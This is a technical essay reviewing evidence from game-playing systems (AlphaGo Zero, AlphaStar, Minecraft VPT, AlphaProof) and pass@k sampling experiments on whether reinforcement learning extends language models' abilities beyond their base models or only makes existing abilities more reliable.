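AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started with random weights. Before each move, a search ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network's move probabilities and its estimate of who was winning. The search usually selected better moves than the network alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's move probabilities and to predict the winner. A better network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

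AlphaGo Zero's network learned from each position how strongly to prefer every available move, while a win-or-loss reward gives at most one bit of information for a whole game. It is therefore misleading to compare its training steps directly with those of a language model that gets one score per rollout.

AlphaGo Zero's first run took three days, 4.9 million games and 700,000 training steps. For comparison, the team trained a network of the same design on human games. That network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that in 2016 defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

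This comparison supports the defender's claim that reinforcement learning can go past imitation, because the two networks had the same design. The timing gives weaker support to the claim that passing human level takes far more training. AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly throughout its three-day run and did not appear to slow down at human level. It started from nothing and needed only half the run to overtake a program that had beaten one of the world's best players, although that still took hundreds of thousands of training steps.

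A better network also helped AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on the same games, switching to a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging two separate networks into one added around another 600. If we compared the two programs only by their training steps, we would therefore credit reinforcement learning with gains that came partly from engineering.

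A second run used a larger network and lasted 40 days, with 29 million games and 3.1 million training steps. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had started from human games and then trained by the same reinforcement learning method. It had already beaten top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games evidently didn't prevent superhuman play. Master also used hand-designed features, so we can't tell from its defeat whether starting from human games held it back. DeepMind soon applied a more general version of the algorithm to chess and shogi, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

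### How much of the strength came from search

Silver and colleagues also tested the 40-day network without any search, simply playing the move it considered most probable. These are their ratings:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---:|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master with search | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee with search | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan with search (beat the European champion in 2015) | 3,144 |
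| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Search added more than 2,100 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. After 29 million training games, the network alone was slightly weaker than the program that had beaten the European champion, and almost 700 points below the one that had beaten Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero was clearly superhuman only when its trained network was combined with a great deal of computation before each move, though people often cite it as proof that reinforcement learning produces superhuman ability.

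The table doesn't completely separate the network's contribution from that of search, because the network learned from moves that search had found. Without search during training, the network might have been much weaker. Search was also not enough by itself, since earlier Go programs that relied on it and used hand-designed rules instead of deep networks reached only amateur strength.

In the original AlphaGo, the reward-trained network beat the imitation network head to head, but the full program played better when its search took candidate moves from the imitation network. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. Reward training had thus made the network better on a single attempt but less useful for generating options, the kind of trade-off that pass@k measures in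 language models.

Reward training did improve another part of the search, AlphaGo's network for judging who was winning. This network worked better when it learned from games played by the reward-trained player. The complete program needed reinforcement learning, though someone who looked only at the candidate moves could conclude that the training had been a waste of time.

### StarCraft and Minecraft: when reward alone finds nothing

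A Go player has at most a few hundred legal moves each turn, and even random play finishes a game with a winner. A language model has many more choices, and random text almost never solves a maths problem. The computer games StarCraft II and Minecraft are closer to the language model's situation than Go is.

In StarCraft II, players build armies and fight in real time with incomplete information about their opponents. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game, chooses from about 10^26 possible actions at each step. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained it to imitate recorded human games. This version earned an average rating of 3,699 on the official online ladder, above 84% of ranked players.

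After imitation training, DeepMind trained 12 AlphaStar agents by reinforcement learning for 44 days in a league, where each agent played against current and past versions of the others. Each agent used 32 specialised processors, for a total of nearly 17,000 processor-days. The three main agents finished with ratings between 5,835 and 6,275, above 99.8% of ranked players. They were far better than agents trained by imitation alone, but these ratings don't show that AlphaStar could beat the best players.

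Smaller experiments tested what the human data contributed. All of these runs had the same budget, and the ratings are on a separate scale where a bot that never acts scores 0:

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---:|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation model | 1,020 |
| With a KL penalty for leaving the imitation model | 1,400 |
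| With rewards for following sampled human strategies as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, reinforcement learning did worse than the game's own "very easy" bot, which scored 418. Starting from the imitation model helped greatly, but further training added only 84 points unless the researchers also kept the agent close to human play. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it tries air units, so it stops trying them. Keeping the agent close to human play makes it use such strategies long enough to become good at them.

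The contrast is even starker in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into increasingly advanced tools. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), an OpenAI project, trained a model to imitate people in about 70,000 hours of online video. A second model worked out which keys and mouse movements the players had used. The imitation model could chop down trees and occasionally build a crafting table, which players need for making tools. It built 0.19 tables per hour, while experienced players hired by OpenAI built 5.44.

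The team then used reinforcement learning to train the model to get a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. A proficient player usually needs more than 20. The model also earned rewards for the items needed along the way.

A model trained by reinforcement learning from random weights earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. Getting a log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, which a random player that attacks half the time would manage about once in 10^18 tries. Training that started from the imitation model got as far as iron ore and furnaces, then stalled at smelting iron. Baker and colleagues think it stalled because the imitation model was too unlikely to smelt iron, even when it had the materials.

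What got past this point was more imitation. The researchers trained the model further on videos of the early part of the game, then repeated the reinforcement learning. The results compare with those of human players as follows:

| Item obtained within ten minutes | Model | Human players |
|---|---:|---:|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

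The model did better than the human players, who were proficient but not the world's best, on iron pickaxes and about as well on diamonds. The diamond pickaxe looks like a capability gain as defined here, because the imitation model never got beyond crafting tables, and even with extra training on recordings of hired players it reached only stone tools. But the gain depended on imitation to bring the next step within reach, as the theoretical results on coverage would suggest.

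The KL penalty that the defender had worried about let training go further in this game too. When the researchers removed it, progress stopped after about 100,000 episodes, probably because the model forgot skills before it reached the stage where those skills would have earned a reward.

By the defender's standard of roughly 10% of pretraining, the Minecraft run was long. It took about 1.3 million episodes, or 14 billion video frames, equivalent to 22 years of continuous play. Pretraining made about 30 passes through 70,000 hours of video at 20 frames per second, for a total of some 150 billion frames. If the smaller model used for reinforcement learning had the same pretraining, the reward training covered about 9% as many frames. This compares frames rather than training steps, but it is one of the few cases where we can make any comparison.

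### Formal proof

Mathematics becomes more like a game when a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before it. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned to write such proofs. It combined a pretrained language model with the approach behind AlphaGo Zero and used Lean to check its proofs.

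Unlike a system that learns a game by playing against itself, a system that learns to prove theorems needs a supply of theorems. Mathematicians write most of their problems in ordinary language, so DeepMind used a language model to translate them into Lean. This produced 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). A summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* by DAIR.AI, an education group, says they came from about a million original problems. A poor translation can still be useful for training, because Lean checks the proof against the statement as written, even if that statement differs from the original problem.

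AlphaProof attempted the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. It solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, together solved four, a score equivalent to a silver medal. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) reports that this took several days of computation, whereas contestants have nine hours.

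AlphaProof shows that the method used for board games can work in a field where the model writes symbolic text and has unlimited possible steps to choose from. It doesn't show reinforcement learning taking a language model past human level, since some students did better and professional mathematicians work on much harder problems. Its result also depended on heavy computation at the time of the contest, so the length of training alone can't explain it. General-purpose language models have since produced mathematical results of their own.

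### How far the game analogy carries

The most impressive results in games depended on conditions that language models rarely have. AlphaGo Zero had perfect knowledge of the rules, so it could simulate any sequence of moves and score every finished game without a person or an unreliable reward model. Silver and colleagues say that their approach applies most directly to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both can see everything. Automatic checks on maths and code are fairly close to game scoring in reliability, but 29 million attempts at a persuasive essay would be of little use if nobody could judge them.

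Playing against itself also gave AlphaGo Zero an endless supply of suitable opponents. A pass/fail reward provides the most information when the player wins about half the time, as it does against an evenly matched opponent. The opponent improves with the player, so the games stay informative at any level. A language model training on a fixed set of problems eventually solves most of them and keeps failing the rest, so extra training steps teach it less and less. AlphaProof's 80 million statements partly substituted for an evenly matched opponent. Even with self-play, exploration can fail, as it did in the StarCraft experiments without human data.

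However, a language model begins with far more knowledge than any of these systems did, which should reduce the reward training it needs, perhaps by a great deal. In StarCraft and Minecraft, a few years or decades of recorded human play made the difference between learning almost nothing and reaching a high level. Pretraining on text covers vastly more subjects and includes explanations of how experts solve problems. AlphaGo Zero had to discover even the most basic tactics for itself, so the millions of training steps it took don't show that a language model will need millions too.

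AlphaStar and the Minecraft model are better comparisons because they began by imitating people. They support the commenter's view that pretraining provides something essential, but offer little support for the idea that a short run of reward training is enough. Both needed long reward training to reach the level of good or excellent players, and neither clearly surpassed the best. AlphaGo Master, which also started from human play, did surpass the best human Go players, with the help of search before every move.

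A language model can also use extra computation before it answers, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning or checking several attempts. This resembles search, though in ordinary language the model may have no exact way to tell which line of reasoning is best. If reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to use that extra computation well, a fairly short run could produce a large improvement, and the number of training steps would be a poor guide to how far the model could go.

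## Sampling experiments: what the base model solves in many attempts

Reward training made AlphaGo's network better at choosing a single move but worse at suggesting varied moves for the search to try. Language models can show a similar trade-off. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more of the problems when given enough attempts. Many researchers took this as evidence that reinforcement learning only makes existing ability more reliable, though others have disputed it on several grounds.

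### Models, tasks and sampling

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning and released. Most were Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 7, 14 or 32 billion weights, and one was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Those groups had used GRPO on problems from the standard collections GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), rewarding only correct final answers. The team also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models with strong results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for good secondary-school students.

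The programming comparisons started from models that already had further training after pretraining. One was an instruction-tuned Qwen model, which was then trained for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems. Another, the starting point for DeepCoder-14B, had already learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. For visual problems, the team used geometry questions with diagrams to train a Qwen model that accepts images.

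The models sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and could write up to 16,384 tokens, or about 32,000 in the comparison with DeepCoder-14B. At each position, the software discarded the least likely tokens, which made up the last 5% of probability. The team gave both models in each pair the same instructions, without worked examples. If anything, this put the base models at a disadvantage, because base models usually do better with a few examples in the prompt.

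To estimate pass@k, the researchers drew *n* attempts per problem, typically 128, 256 or 1,024, and counted the *c* correct ones. They then computed

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that include a correct one. If one attempt in 128 succeeds, the problem counts as half solved at *k* = 64 and fully solved at *k* = 128. A single lucky answer can therefore matter a great deal at the far end of a curve.

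### Where the curves cross

In mathematics, the base models caught up with their trained versions after tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and maths questions, the 32-billion-weight base model led its trained version by about 9% at *k* = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B started with leads of up to nearly 30% on the 2024 AIME, but their base models eventually overtook them. The programming and visual tests showed the same pattern.

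On the 30 AIME problems, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed. Training raised the success rate on many problems from low to nearly 100%, but it also increased the number of problems that the model never solved.

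The gap may exist because the trained models' output had become less varied. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lost variety explains only part of the gap. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Using 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 during training raised pass@k a little, though the team could run this setup for only 220 steps.

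### Whether the base model already had the solutions

Two models can solve the same problems in different ways, so the team also compared the solutions themselves. They measured how well the base model predicts the trained model's answers, using the usual metric, perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −log *p* over the answer's tokens, the same average that pretraining lowers. A low value means that the base model assigns the answer a high probability per token.

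For each of two AIME problems, the researchers sampled 16 answers from a 7-billion-parameter base model and 16 from its trained version. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers was in the lower part of the range for its own answers, so training had moved the model towards text that was already relatively likely under the base model.

Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity can hide a single very unlikely idea. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one unusual idea, and the base model gives the token that introduces it a probability of one in a million. That token adds ln(1,000,000)/1,000, or about 0.014, to the average negative log-probability per token, which raises the perplexity by about 1.4%. The solution would look ordinary on this test, even though the base model would almost never produce it.

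The sampling results are better evidence, as long as the base model reached its correct answers through sound reasoning. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For the AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a sound solution for 5 of 6 (a seventh was unclear), and the trained model for 4 of 6. On visual problems, each model had a sound solution for 7 of 8.

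### More steps and other algorithms

The team also trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base model itself, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems with no KL penalty. Each step used 128 problems and eight rollouts per problem. These are the results, in percent:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
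| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On new problems from the same source, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points over the same steps. By the end, the model had seen each training problem about 29 times, so a large part of the later improvement was probably specific to those problems.

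This counts against the idea that more steps on the same problems will eventually produce new abilities. But 450 steps, or about 460,000 rollouts, is far fewer than the 100,000 steps that counted as a large amount of RL in the earlier example. Pass@256 also had not fallen on every test by step 150. On MATH500, an easier test, it was one point above the base model's and dropped below it only later.

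Models trained with GRPO and five other algorithms scored similarly on new problems, between 23.8% and 28.1% with one attempt. The base model reached 69.1% with 256 attempts, and Yue and colleagues treat the gap of more than 40 points as unused potential. If they are right, a better or longer run could make a model much more accurate without teaching it to solve anything new, so a large improvement from a long run would not by itself support the defender.

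The authors left open whether scaling up the training would let a model surpass its base model. In slides for a later conference talk, they reported that their conclusion also held in a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a stronger model from the French company Mistral. They limited their summary to "current RLVR in the open-source community" and suggested that the limit might be overcome with more data and compute, better exploration, feedback on partial solutions, or tools that bring in outside information.

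### Distillation as a contrast

Pass@k can detect an improvement, as a test of distillation shows. In distillation, a smaller model learns to predict a stronger model's solutions, using the same kind of training as pretraining. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight Qwen maths model trained this way on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Its pass@k was well above the base model's at every *k*, whereas the reward-trained version of the same base model fell below the base model at high *k*.

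A network of this size evidently has room for more ability than its pretraining gave it. Distillation trains a model on complete solutions that it might never have written, while reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model writes itself. Yue and colleagues argue that pretraining makes the search for these solutions possible, because random text would almost never earn a reward, but also limits it, because attempts that stray far from familiar text usually fail.

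Distillation needs a teacher that is already better than the student, so it can't show how to surpass the best available teacher. DeepSeek-R1 had already gone through a great deal of reinforcement learning. If that training gave it new abilities, distillation passed them on. If it only made existing abilities reliable, the student may have gained mainly from the knowledge in DeepSeek-R1's larger base model. The comparison with a 7-billion-weight base model can't show which explanation is right.

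### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would hit the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time, and a model that can rule out implausible values should do better. The base model's high score at large *k* might therefore reflect guessing. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) call pass@k a flawed measure for this reason. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the model's written reasoning) are correct.

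They applied it to DAPO-32B and its base model, using an 8-billion-weight language model to check each chain of thought several times. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of the same paper, report that the base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k. But when the reasoning was scored too, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every *k* up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 contest, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised their solutions.

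Yue and colleagues partly answer this by checking solutions by hand, but they cover only a handful of AIME problems and a smaller model. One base-model solution that they print as correct shows how hard such judgements can be. The problem asks how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then uses 805 where it should have 905. The two errors cancel, so it reaches the right answer, 73. Its final method is sound, but a strict marker would reject the working.

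Guessing can't explain all of the crossings. The base model had its 9% lead on Minerva, where answers often have complicated forms that are hard to hit by accident. Wen and colleagues found no improvement from training on this benchmark, even when they scored the reasoning. They attribute this to a mismatch in subject matter, since Minerva contains many physics problems and DAPO-32B trained only on maths problems with whole-number answers. If they are right, whatever the model gained from training did not carry over to a neighbouring subject.

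The checking model is another weak point. Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a base model that skips steps may fail even when it has found a valid solution. They inspected some of the rejected cases by hand and agreed with the verdicts. Still, part of the gap could come from reinforcement learning teaching the model to write out all its steps.

Programming avoids most of this difficulty, because a program that passes every test is unlikely to be a guess. The two teams got different results here. Yue and colleagues found that the starting models caught up on programming problems, including in the comparison with DeepCoder-14B. Wen and colleagues tested AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which, like DeepCoder-14B, started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k was higher than its starting model's on most versions of LiveCodeBench, up to 1,024 attempts.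 Skywork-OR1 gave a similar result, with the gains at large *k* coming only from medium and hard problems. Since both teams tested a model that started from a distilled one, the training recipe and the choice of problems probably matter a lot.

Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding answers alone favours sound reasoning on average. Let *q* be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. With a large group of rollouts, the average credit under GRPO is

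(1 − *q*)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning and −*q*(α − β)/σ for faulty reasoning,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If α is greater than β, training makes sound reasoning more common. For *q* = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, the two averages are about +2.2 and −0.25. A third of the rewarded attempts would still be lucky guesses, and each would get as much credit as a real solution.

The proof shows why training can work without anyone checking the reasoning, but it needs a base model that sometimes reasons correctly, because if *q* is zero there is no sound reasoning to reward. The theorem therefore fits elicitation at least as well as a capability gain. When Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO-style training, sound reasoning became more common from the earliest stages and carried over to new questions. Even if training does produce a new ability here, it seems to start doing so early.

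### New successes behind a falling average

A model can learn to solve some problems and lose the ability to solve others. If it loses more than it gains, its average pass@k falls, which hides the gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, looked for such gains in a Qwen maths model with 7 billion weights. They trained it for 20 passes, or epochs, through about 7,500 competition problems, with eight rollouts per problem in each pass. The run used more than a million rollouts but took only 140 steps because the batches were large.

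Their argument begins with the pass@k formula. Raising a problem's success rate *p* by a small amount raises its pass@k by *k*(1 − *p*)^(*k*−1) times that amount. At *p* = 1/8 and *k* = 256, this factor is less than a trillionth. So once a problem has even one success in eight rollouts, its estimated success rate is high enough that improving it further would add practically nothing to pass@256. Training on the problem can still raise pass@1, but it also concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often, which can harm its performance on other problems. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. By the end of the run, 64% of the training weight was on problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts, up from 16% at the start.

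Averaged over Minerva and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, the starting model's pass@1 was about 27% and its pass@256 was just under 80%. After epoch 5, or about 35 steps, pass@1 had risen to 37.3% and pass@256 had fallen to 75.2%. Another 105 steps, to epoch 20, brought them to 37.7% and 70.6%. Nearly all of the improvement in single attempts therefore came in the first 35 steps or so, while about half of the drop in pass@256 came afterwards.

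Some of the early gain may have come from better formatting rather than better mathematics. Models in this experiment had to put their final answer in a box. When Chen and colleagues relaxed the marking to accept a correct answer in any box, the base model's scores improved on every benchmark. They interpret part of the gain from a short run as the model learning to follow instructions and present its answer properly, which is a clear case of elicitation.

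The team then followed 265 problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. After epoch 2, the model solved 70 of them at least once. By epoch 20, that number had dropped to 38, and the model no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the starting model could solve. The average alone would show a loss and hide the 38 gains.

It is harder to say how many of those gains are real. If a model has a small chance of solving a problem, it can easily get no correct answers in one set of 256 attempts and one in the next. If that chance hasn't changed, a single success is equally likely to fall in either set. With five successes, the probability that all of them fall in the second set is about 3%. Of the 38 problems, 17 had at least two correct answers and only three had at least five. Some problems probably did become easier, but the evidence for any particular one is usually weak.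 The evidence for the losses is stronger, since 32 of the lost problems had five or more correct answers before training.

In another experiment, the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the starting model's on both of the harder benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the drop was larger when they trained on the problems the model solved most often.

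Under GRPO, a problem that the model fails in all eight attempts provides no training signal. This experiment instead gave every wrong answer a score of −1 without subtracting the group's average, so the model was never rewarded for a correct answer and learned only to avoid the wrong ones it had just written. The improvement at *k* = 256 may therefore have come from trying a wider range of answers instead of repeating the same mistakes. The model could also already solve many of these problems given enough attempts. If it has a 99% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts, it still has about an 87% chance of failing all of the first eight.

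Chen and colleagues turned this into a training method that concentrates on problems with few or no successes. Its pass@256 matched or beat the starting model's on all four benchmarks. On the 2025 AIME, ordinary GRPO lowered pass@256 from 53.3% to 46.7%, while the new method raised it to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, the new method's pass@256 was within half a point of the starting model's. Its pass@1 was a little lower than GRPO's.

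These results come from single runs with one 7-billion-weight model and one training set. They weaken the argument that a falling pass@k shows a fixed limit, because changing which problems the model trained on removed the fall. They offer little support for training longer in the ordinary way, because stopping after 5 epochs kept most of the gain in pass@1 and avoided much of the fall in pass@k.

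### A search agent that improved at every *k*

In all the maths experiments above, the model answers from its own knowledge. *KARL* (2026), a report by the research group at the software company Databricks, describes an agent that searches a large collection of documents before answering. The team started from GLM 4.5 Air, an open model that had already been through post-training, so it was not a base model in the sense used here. The agent could only search, read the results and summarise its own history when it grew too long.

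One version trained on questions that ask for a report combining findings from many biomedical papers. The team scored each report from 0 to 1 according to how many of the required facts it contained. Over three rounds of training, the average score rose from 0.66 to 0.85. The best score among *k* attempts, called max@k, also rose at every *k* they tested, up to 16. After the third round, a single attempt by the trained model matched the starting model's best of eight, and the trained model's best of two beat the starting model's best of sixteen.

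A second version learned to find a single person, place or other entity that satisfies several clues. Before training, the team removed questions that the starting model always or never answered correctly. After one round of training, the model solved 37% of the questions it had never answered correctly before in at least one of 16 attempts. It did not fail all 16 attempts on any question that the starting model had always answered correctly. The researchers conclude that training expanded the model's abilities. But with only 16 attempts per question, the model will solve some previously unsolved questions by chance, as in the overtraining study.

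The length of training does not obviously explain why KARL improved where the maths models did not. A third version of KARL, trained on both tasks together, used about 160,000 rollouts over two rounds, far fewer than the roughly one million in the overtraining study. But each rollout was much longer, with up to 200 search steps, so the difference in computation may have been smaller than the difference in rollouts.

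Tool use over many steps is a more likely explanation. Small gains in the reliability of each search or summary compound over a long attempt, as in the 50-step example earlier. In an experiment on the second version, much of the gain came from better summaries. With GLM 4.5 Air doing both the searching and the summarising, the success rate was 44%. Replacing only the summariser with the trained model raised it to 54%, while replacing only the searcher raised it to 46%. With the trained model in both roles, it was 57%. GLM 4.5 Air also often used up all 200 steps without settling on an answer. Better prompts or software might have led it to write better summaries and finish on time, in which case these improvements would count as elicitation.

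The starting model could also matter. GLM 4.5 Air had already gone through post-training before KARL began, which may have removed some of the variety that helps a raw base model at high *k*. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues saw the curves cross in programming even when they started from instruction-tuned and distilled models.

KARL's measurements also stop at 16 attempts, whereas the curves in Yue and colleagues' maths tests crossed after tens or hundreds, so GLM 4.5 Air might catch up with more attempts. It starts further behind than the maths models did. In the overtraining study, the starting model needed at most four attempts to match one attempt by the GRPO-trained model, compared with eight in KARL, although the scores differ in kind because a report can be partly right and a maths answer can't. Running GLM 4.5 Air a few hundred times per question would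 show whether its curve eventually crosses the trained model's. If the test also gave it the trained model's summariser, unreliable summaries would be a much less likely explanation for any question it still failed every time.

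## Experiments with longer training runs

Yue and colleagues followed their maths model for only 450 steps, and the overtraining run lasted 140, so both may have stopped too early. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) credits this objection to ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning), a 2025 project at the chip company NVIDIA. The ProRL researchers argued that most studies end training after a few hundred steps, before a model has had time to explore and learn new ways of reasoning.

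The cleanest test would be to extend a training run and change nothing else. In most long runs, researchers also change the training problems, the algorithm or the number of rollouts, so it is hard to tell what the extra steps contributed.

### ProRL and its plateau

In ProRL, NVIDIA researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on a mixture of reasoning tasks. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the run took about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). The NVIDIA researchers claimed that a run this long finds strategies beyond the starting model's abilities, so the trained model solves some problems that the starting model never solves.

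The gains depended on the task. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, say the evidence for gains comes from two-dimensional puzzles made of letters, which the starting model did badly on. The puzzles are from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning tasks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, see the same pattern in ProRL's results and their own. Training raises pass@k at large *k* mostly on tasks where the starting model solved few problems.

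Cheng and colleagues saw this after 200 training steps rather than thousands. They trained a base model, Qwen3-14B, on maths problems and tested it on BoxNet, another Reasoning Gym task. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 34% and the trained model solved 51%, or 67% when the training set also included 5,000 programming problems. On the 2024 AIME, however, the maths training lowered the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 90% to 83%. Although the run had few steps, each step used 8,192 rollouts, for a total of about 1.6 million.

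Besides training for longer, ProRL used a KL penalty, periodic resets of the reference model and measures to keep the model's output varied, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length either. The resets could matter a great deal, because they let the model move further from its starting point than the KL penalty would otherwise allow. Sun and colleagues say that training on a large mixture of tasks also makes it hard to tell how or why a model found a new strategy.

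NVIDIA later extended the run, which better tests the effect of training length. Its paper *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports the scores below. The last three rows come from BroRL, a different way of continuing training from the same 3,000-step model. The hours count only the training after step 3,000, on 64 processors.

| Method | Training steps | Extra hours | Maths | Code | Reasoning Gym |
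|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ProRL | 2,000 | – | 60.14 | 51.43 | 59.06 |
| ProRL | 3,000 | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| ProRL | 3,225 | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| ProRL | 3,535 | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| BroRL | 3,107 | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| BroRL | 3,134 | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| BroRL | 3,419 | 394 | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

Between steps 3,000 and 3,535, ProRL gained 0.33 points in maths and 0.16 on Reasoning Gym, where its score fell during the second half of that stretch. The previous 1,000 steps had added 1.55 and 2.23 points respectively. Code scores kept rising slowly, but overall the 535 steps took 134 hours on 64 processors and brought very little improvement.

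### More rollouts instead of more steps

ProRL used 16 rollouts per problem, while BroRL (Broadened Reinforcement Learning) used 512. As the waiting-time calculation showed, larger groups reduce the number of steps before the first success but not the number of rollouts.

*BroRL* (2025) gives another reason to use large groups. Probabilities must add up to 1, so an update that changes the probability of the sampled answers also shifts the probability of every unsampled answer, including correct ones. In the paper's analysis, this shift can lower the total probability of correct answers even when every correct answer in the sample receives positive credit. The effect shrinks as the group grows, and in simulations a large enough group removed these drops entirely.

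After 123 hours, BroRL scored higher than the 134-hour ProRL run by 0.83 points in maths, 0.74 in code and 1.37 on Reasoning Gym. These differences are small, and each method appears to have been run only once. BroRL's best scores came after 394 hours, and there is no ProRL run of that length to compare them with.

BroRL also shows that step counts can be misleading. It overtook the 535-step ProRL run in only 107 steps and in less total time, although each step took about 55 minutes instead of 15. NVIDIA measured generation speeds of 72.4 rollouts per second for BroRL and 36.5 for ProRL. If both runs kept up those speeds throughout, BroRL generated about 26 million rollouts, compared with about 18 million for ProRL.

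NVIDIA concludes that plateaus come from too little exploration and are not a fundamental limit. The scores show that this plateau was not final, but not whether the improvement came from making 512 attempts at the same problem, because a BroRL step also averages over many more rollouts in total. Khatri and colleagues fixed the total number of rollouts per step and varied the number per problem from 8 to 32, which hardly changed the results. Increasing the total batch did improve the final score. BroRL's gain may therefore owe as much to its bigger batches as to broader exploration, though very large groups might still have an effect of their own, since Khatri and colleagues did not test anything near 512 rollouts per problem. NVIDIA's table also reports average scores and not pass@k, so we can't tell from it whether BroRL solved problems that were previously out of reach.

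### A rare method overtaking a common one

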